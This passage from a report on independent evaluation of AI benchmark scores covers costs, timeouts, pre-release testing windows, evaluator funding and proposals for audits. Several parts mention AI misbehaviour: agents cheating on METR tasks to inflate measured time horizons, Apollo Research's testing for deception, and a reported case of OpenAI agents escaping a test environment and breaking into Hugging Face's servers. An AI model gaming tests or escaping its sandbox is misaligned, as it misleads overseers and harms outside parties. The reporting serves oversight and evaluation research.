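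The ranges are wide because models' prices differ greatly and some scaffolds use far more tokens than others. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. At those prices, 290 FrontierMath attempts that each used the full million tokens would cost between $4,350 and $21,750, depending on the mix of tokens read and written. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 and $0.40 per million, the same attempts would cost $29 to $116.

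Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On a web browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

Repeating every run eight times to measure the agents' consistency would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Evaluators can save money by using fewer problems, but this works much better for simple questions than for agent tasks. Hugging Face reports that researchers reduced the MMLU knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks, the best method cut the work by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 while keeping models in nearly the same order. Checking a claimed percentage requires more problems than ranking models does, because a small sample gives a less precise score.

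### Same-day results and slow ones

An evaluator with a finished test and working software can be very fast. In *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (February 2025), Epoch AI announced that it had rebuilt its software so that in many cases it could add results on the day of a model's release. FrontierMath was not yet on the hub, so this plan first applied to simpler tests such as GPQA Diamond.

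Early access can remove the wait after release. METR's report on o3 and o4-mini came out on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released them, because METR had already spent up to three weeks testing. By the time of GPT-5.4, Epoch AI also had early access, so it could run FrontierMath before the model's release.

Technical problems can delay an evaluator who has access to both the model and the test. When Epoch AI tried to run GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, API requests kept timing out in its scaffold. While its staff worked on the problem, they entered the questions by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model scored 31%, up from the previous record of 19%, so the manual work gave the public an important result sooner. Entering questions by hand would be much less practical for the 290 problems in the easier tiers, or for ten repeated runs.

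Timeouts are a particular risk with models that think for a long time. In Epoch AI's tests of hosting companies, the software timed out after ten minutes by default, which allows 60,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second. An evaluator can raise the limit, but the connection is more likely to fail during a longer request.

Open-weight models are publicly available, but evaluating them often takes longer than expected because the evaluator first has to find a host that runs them properly. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually do this by running a public benchmark through several hosts and trying to reproduce a known score. Epoch AI calls this process laborious and costly, and one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long. The evaluator can trust a host with a private test only after this check, and faults may still appear, as they did with DeepSeek-V3.2 on Fireworks.

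Developers also run into technical trouble with their own tests. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. Leaving out 23 problems saves repair time, but an outsider who uses all 500 is running a slightly different test.

### Grok 4 and the price of haste

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and paid Epoch AI to test it on FrontierMath. The API had timeouts and network errors. For Tier 4, Epoch AI did not retry failed requests and moved the affected problems straight to scoring, which usually meant marking them wrong, citing the "highly time-sensitive nature of the evaluations".

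Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems, a score of 2%, but eight others had API errors. If it had solved those eight as well, it would have scored 9 out of 48, or about 19%, more than the 10% with which Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later set a record.

A true score of 19% is very unlikely. Of the 40 problems unaffected by errors, Grok 4 solved only one, or 2.5%. At that rate, it would solve an average of 0.2 of the other eight. It therefore probably did badly on Tier 4. But the published uncertainty of 2 points covers only chance, and a reader who saw just the score would not know that errors had affected a sixth of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed the errors and the rule it used to score them.

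Retrying or waiting can clear errors, though not always completely. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, it retried each failed problem at least ten times, but three of the 48 still failed. The model scored 19%, and could have scored as high as 25% if those three had run. On Tiers 1 to 3, a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10%, with 21 of 290 problems marked wrong because of errors. The later Gemini 2.5 Pro also had errors at first, but they did not come back when Epoch AI reran it a few months later under the higher token limit.

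Since November 2025, Epoch AI's default settings have let a run continue if up to 2% of the problems fail. For Tiers 1 to 3, that is at most five problems, which could move the score by less than two points. This seems a sensible compromise between speed and accuracy. On Tier 4, 2% is less than one problem, so none can fail.

### Long tasks and human judges

Many newer tests give a model a large piece of work to do in real time. In MLE-Bench, each attempt at a machine-learning competition runs for 24 hours on one processor, because the agent has to train its own models. An evaluator with 75 processors can run all 75 competitions at once, but still has to wait a day. PaperBench allows 12 hours per paper, and METR's RE-Bench allows up to eight hours for each of its seven research tasks.

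Failures also waste more time when attempts are long. If the virtual machine breaks in the 23rd hour of an MLE-Bench attempt, the evaluator may lose the whole day, whereas a FrontierMath attempt that fails after five minutes wastes only those five minutes. Such faults can be common. Hugging Face reports that problems with the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs on two benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

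Then someone has to read what the agent did. METR saved a lot of this reading in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by using another AI model to search 385 runs for cheating. Staff read the 27 runs it flagged and judged 14 to be genuine cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting the 14 runs as failures cut this estimate from about 3 hours and 48 minutes to 2 hours and 45 minutes.

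This review affected the result far more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted the model's cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An evaluator who relied on the automatic grader to save time would have published the higher figure. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

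Human grading takes even longer when there is no simple right answer. PaperBench breaks its 20 papers into 8,316 criteria. At one minute per criterion, a person would need 139 hours, or more than 17 eight-hour working days, to grade a single model. The benchmark therefore uses a language model as the grader, which costs about $1,320.

The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers by how much human effort they take. It estimates that light, fully automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, where staff also look for the best prompts and attacks by hand, take one to two weeks. The most thorough tests take several weeks and can include experts questioning the model at length, and studies of whether people do better at a task with the model than with an internet search. These studies need participants, a comparison group and tasks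 that are informative but harmless. The institute made these estimates before February 2025, when AI agents worked for shorter periods, so they may now be too low.

### How much time evaluators get before release

An evaluator that tests an unreleased model usually has to finish before the launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have published. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen checked parts of it. The table shows some of the entries for METR and the AI Security Institute from 2025 and early 2026, along with METR's own dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the institute's November 2026 cyber test.

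| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Access from 22 September |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days from first access to preliminary report |
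| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cyber test from 10 to 13 November |

These periods are not strictly comparable, because some describe how long the evaluator had the model and others how long it spent testing. An evaluator that receives a model a week before launch doesn't get a full week of testing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues put the time for evaluation at less than a week. Anthropic called that arrangement "fairly short notice".

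The institute's testing time fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, ten weeks later. Two models are too few to show a trend, and a practised team can test a similar model faster. Still, by the institute's estimates, three working days allow automated tests but little human investigation.

Sometimes a short testing period produces no result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later. It expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments, and gave no formal assessment. This was more informative than a hurried verdict because readers knew the question was still open.

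Even when testing is quick, publication can be slow. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a week but published its report on 4 April 2025, at least five weeks after the model's release. For newer models, the testing time is often unknown. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions and documents METR received from OpenAI, but not how long METR had them.

More time lets evaluators write tests for a particular model, fix bugs and repeat surprising results. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test also requires more support from the developer's employees and can interfere with the release schedule.

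### Rules on evaluation time

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the main official document with a figure for how long evaluation should take. Companies can sign it to help show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (AI Office, *Code of Practice*, 2025). As miclchen quotes it, an appendix calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, also says 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems.

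Every period in the table above is shorter than the Code's twenty business days (four weeks), though outside testers have sometimes had longer. They had access to early versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before OpenAI released it in May 2024, according to miclchen. The AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 five business days before launch, a quarter of the Code's figure.

Signatories of the Code must have independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a company can skip this step if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code covers dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It doesn't speed up checks of a mathematics score like OpenAI's 25% for o3, so an evaluator such as Epoch AI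 still depends on the developer's goodwill for early access.

Britain relies on developers' voluntary cooperation even for safety tests. As of August 2026, it had announced no mandatory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The following month, TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cited a Financial Times report that the AI Security Institute had received no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month.

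## What makes an outside score believable

Most readers can't rerun an outside evaluation. FrontierMath's problems are private, and even a public test takes money and software that few people have. Readers have to judge a score largely by who produced it and on what terms. Five conditions make it easier to trust:

- The evaluator has no stake in whether the score is high or low.
- It is free to publish the result, whatever it is.
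- It discloses who funds it and who paid for the test.
- It controls the test, including the problems, the grading and the decision about who sees them.
- It keeps records that others can inspect.

These conditions matter even when the evaluator makes no mistakes and nobody alters a score. Suppose a model would solve exactly half of a large pool of problems, and an evaluator tests it on 290 of them. The standard error is 2.9 points, so the score will usually land a little above or below 50%. If the developer blocks publication whenever the score is below 50%, the published scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

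### Who pays Epoch AI

Epoch AI gets most of its money from donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000, and the stated amounts total about $50 million since June 2022. About 96% of that came from one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI says the same grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking.

The list of funders also covers work for four developers whose models Epoch AI tests.

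| Developer | Work that Epoch AI lists |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024–25); a FrontierMath data audit and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); testing the AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

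Epoch AI discloses the amount of nearly every donation but not what it earns from any of its paid work for developers, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Outsiders can therefore tell only that developers provide less than half of its income. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit on its mission, mainly its public research, so losing a big client would leave less money for that research.

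The 2026 data audit for OpenAI is presumably the one that led to version 2 of FrontierMath. If so, the corrections were made for OpenAI and raised its own models' scores. Rival models' scores rose too, and the ranking stayed similar, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured OpenAI.

### How Epoch AI measures up

Epoch AI sells no models, so it is better placed to evaluate them than a developer testing its own. But it advertises evaluation as a service to developers, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks that it doesn't name, so readers can't tell whether it owns shares in a company whose model it has tested. The hope of further contracts is the more serious conflict, because one FrontierMath score is unlikely to move a diversified portfolio much.

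Epoch AI does well on freedom to publish. Its FrontierMath contract lets it publish evaluations of any model without asking OpenAI. Google commissioned Epoch AI's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and xAI paid for *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. Epoch AI states in both reports that it kept editorial control.

Any evaluator can claim to be independent, so the contents of its reports are better evidence. For its report on Google's Deep Think, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili to try the model on eight problems from his own research. In six of them, Deep Think cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the result in question. Ivanisvili found OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro substantially better on this point. Google paid for the report, and a client with a veto would probably have cut that comparison.

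Epoch AI's judgement calls in these two paid tests also didn't all favour the developers. It accepted correct answers from Deep Think that were in the wrong format, which added about three points to Google's score on the easier tiers. For Grok 4, it marked Tier 4 problems as wrong when connection errors occurred, which could only lower xAI's score. These calls don't suggest a bias, though two cases are too few to rule one out.

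A client can still influence what the public learns, without changing a report, by choosing which models to have tested and when. A developer that expects a poor result can decide not to order a test. Epoch AI limits this influence by also testing leading models that nobody has paid it to test, but only once it has access to them.

Epoch AI's disclosure is now good, except that it omits the amounts paid. Both commissioned reports name the client near the top. Its disclosure failed in November 2024, when it launched FrontierMath under a contract that required OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. An evaluator can't promise disclosure if a client can forbid it. Epoch AI now says it is committed to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

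Control of the test is the weakest point. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to most of them. Another evaluator who doubts Epoch AI's score for an OpenAI model needs OpenAI's agreement to get the private problems and check it, so OpenAI can prevent a second opinion on its own model. The contract allows this, though no one has reported OpenAI doing it.

Outsiders can inspect full logs for most of the tests Epoch AI runs, but they can see only the public samples for FrontierMath, the benchmark over which a developer has the most control. Epoch AI could partly fix this by letting a second evaluator read the private logs under a confidentiality agreement. Since the logs contain the benchmark's problems, this would probably need OpenAI's permission as well.

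### The argument over paid evaluation

Critics of paid evaluation worry more about repeat business than bribery. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose the client, and knowing this could affect how it words its conclusions or marks borderline answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for an urgent search for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

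Evaluators can also depend on developers for access, even when developers don't pay them. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body and doesn't depend on developers' fees, yet Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without letting it test the model first. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute. But an evaluator that needs early access to a developer's next model has to consider how the developer will react to a report on the current one.

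Critics also object when a developer has a copy of a test that others use to judge its models, because the developer can tune the models towards the test, perhaps unintentionally. OpenAI denied doing this for o3, but nobody outside the company can check.

Defenders reply that good tests cost more than donors were willing to pay. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which also provided technical expertise. Coefficient Giving gave it $4.1 million in April 2024, but this general support had to cover all its research. A benchmark that OpenAI paid for may have been better than no benchmark. It has since produced scores for many companies' models, including some that embarrassed OpenAI.

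This argument is weaker for Epoch AI now than it was in 2024. A rough estimate based on job adverts is that the first 300 problems cost between $200,000 and $1.1 million. Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant is about 20 times the higher figure. Epoch AI has other things to spend it on, but it could probably pay for a new set of problems without a developer's help. Evaluators with less money, such as MathArena, have fewer choices.

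Defenders add that disclosure and a hold-out set keep the risk under control. There is some evidence for this, since five of the eight Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. Most of the model's successes therefore did not depend on OpenAI having seen the problems. For the easier tiers, though, the hold-out set is too small to reliably reveal an advantage of less than about 21 points. With disclosure, readers know to be careful with a score, but they don't know how many points to subtract.

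OpenAI's payment deserves more suspicion than xAI's. xAI paid for a run on a test it had not seen, and Epoch AI was free to publish a score of 2%. The main risk there is that the evaluator is slightly generous. OpenAI paid for the test itself and received most of the answers, so even an impartial evaluator could report an inflated score. To prevent that, Epoch AI would have to own the problems, as it does for its benchmark of unsolved problems. Better contracts for paid runs would not help.

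### If claims are accurate, why check them?

Epoch AI compared eight developers' claimed scores on GPQA Diamond with its own and found no statistically significant differences. Concern about claimed scores may therefore seem excessive. If developers mostly report honestly, outside testing costs money and reveals few problems.

GPQA Diamond's questions are public, and anyone with an account and a modest budget can run them. A developer that added ten points to its score would risk exposure within days. Developers' claimed scores may be accurate partly because outsiders check them, in which case they would become less reliable if the checks stopped. FrontierMath was different in December 2024, because nobody outside OpenAI could run o3 on it. The eventual outside score was 15 points below OpenAI's claim. The gap has innocent explanations, but the claimed score didn't describe the product that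 people later got.

Even on GPQA Diamond, the claimed score for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ten points higher than Epoch AI's measurement. When a claimed score and an outside score do match, contamination could have inflated both equally.

The objection does show that evaluators needn't check every claim. Suppose they pick one in five at random, and a check always exposes an inflated score. A developer that inflates ten claims then has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of avoiding detection on all ten, so evaluators would keep most of the benefit of checking everything with a fifth of the checks. This works only if the developer can't predict which claims evaluators will choose and if evaluators could test every claim. OpenAI's claim for o3 failed the second requirement, as does any score on a developer's private test or from a model that stays inside the company.

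### What developers have promised

Developers have promised little about letting outsiders repeat their tests. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria. OpenAI got 25% for third-party replication. On the criterion of having an executive responsible for risk, companies got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail.

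Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not making commitments that a competitor has already made.

These figures measure companies' written commitments. OpenAI has given several outside organisations early access to its models, which a low score doesn't reflect. The difference between commitment and practice matters because a company can withdraw a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient, as evaluators who expect early access have found. The frameworks also cover only catastrophic risks, so even a score of 100% for third-party replication would not have obliged OpenAI to let anyone repeat its FrontierMath result.

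Stelling and colleagues complain that companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions. The law may encourage this vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that promised in writing to let outsiders repeat its safety tests would take on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids.

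### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on a developer's employees to warn them of problems. METR learned of a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partway through its tests, early enough to collect most of its results afterwards. It would have been unlikely to discover this from the model's answers alone. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, such warnings may come late or not at all.

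This is why a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 matters for outside testing. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not describe what the three had done.

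Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to a letter from the three who were fired, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

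The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a company that can trust its staff to protect them will be more willing to let evaluators in. But if Korbak's account is complete, OpenAI fired an employee over how he dealt with an evaluator it had invited. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen under either account, because staff who don't know exactly which rule the researchers broke can't be sure how to avoid breaking it.

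The case concerned METR's investigation of a security incident, and nobody has suggested that it involved a benchmark score. It is relevant to scores only indirectly, because it affects what employees feel able to tell an evaluator about model versions, settings and faults.

### Proposals for outside auditors

Three proposals from 2026 would make outside scrutiny more regular, but only one of them is aimed at benchmark scores.

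| Proposal | What outsiders would check | Who would pay | Would it cover benchmark scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (January) | Safety and security claims and practices | Undecided; the paper urges alternatives to payment by the audited company | Only if a score supports a safety or security claim |
| Outside bodies run release benchmarks (May) | The scores that developers publish with a new model | Developers, governments and donors together | Yes |
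| White House accord (September) | Whether a company's internal safety controls work | The companies, which hire the auditors | No, unless a company relies on them in its controls |

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can provide. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

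In this kind of audit, auditors could answer questions that no test can settle, because they would have access to training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff. They could have found out which version of o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, how much computing it used and whether OpenAI had trained it on the problems. But they would have had no reason to look, because a mathematics score isn't a safety claim. They would be more likely to examine a score on a test of hacking or biology if the company had used it to argue that a model was safe to release.

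Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate body, modeled on the US board that oversees public companies' financial auditors, would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews play a loosely similar role for tests, but without any such power.

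The paper's 48 authors include Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI and employees of METR and Apollo Research, three organizations that could gain work if audits became common. These authors took part as individuals, and the safeguards they propose would also restrict their employers. But a proposal for more auditing warrants the same caution as a paid evaluation.

Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state their assumptions and expire automatically when those no longer hold. Benchmark scores could follow the same rule. OpenAI's 25% score for o3 would then have expired the day the company released a different model under that name.

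Under the May proposal, developers would no longer measure benchmark scores. A developer would give an outside body access to a nearly final model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The outside body would use a standard method and publish the results at launch. If the developer wanted its own scaffold used, the outside body would run the test both with the standard method and with that scaffold, and report both scores.

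Supporters of the idea can point out that developers often change their methods. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks and dropped the tool. It averaged Opus 4.5's results over five trials and Opus 4.6's over 25, then went back to five for later models. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks. Developers put these scores side by side in their announcements, although many came from what were effectively different tests.

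The precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers join voluntarily because a good rating sells cars. At first they said the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later.

This is the best of the three proposals for ordinary benchmark scores, but it has gaps. A week is enough for automated tests like FrontierMath if nothing goes wrong, but much too short for tasks that take days or need human graders. Developers would choose the tests, so they could leave out the ones their models do badly on. Someone would also have to confirm that the model tested was the one customers received. And because the rule applies to releases, it would not have covered the most famous disputed score, o3's, which OpenAI announced 117 days before it released the full model. To cover such scores, the rule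 would have to include previews.

Under the proposal, no evaluator should depend on a single funder, and developers should have no seats on an evaluator's board. Epoch AI would struggle to meet the first requirement, since nearly all of its listed donations come from Coefficient Giving. Relying on this donor is probably less harmful than relying on a developer, because a donor without a model in the comparison has no obvious reason to prefer one result. But Epoch AI would have trouble funding its work if Coefficient Giving stopped donating.

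Developers have little reason to submit their models for outside evaluation as long as they can publish their own scores. The hope is that the first company to submit would look honest and that rivals who didn't follow would look evasive. Large customers, including governments, could apply more pressure by refusing to sign contracts for models without outside scores.

The White House accord has the most political weight, but it has the least to do with scores. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, an internal team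 to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee everything. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

In early December the companies agreed on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, well before any audit takes place.

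The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that critics of paid evaluation like least. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. The question is still a good one, and Brundage and colleagues had already proposed an answer in January.

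OpenAI moved first, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to work inside the company. It said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he said evaluators would have the same access as employees. Altman was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

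Employee-level access would help evaluators check scores as well as safety. An evaluator with this access could look up which model version produced an announced result and how many attempts the company allowed, probably within a few days. A company could also ask the auditor it hires under the accord to check these details, though the accord doesn't require it.
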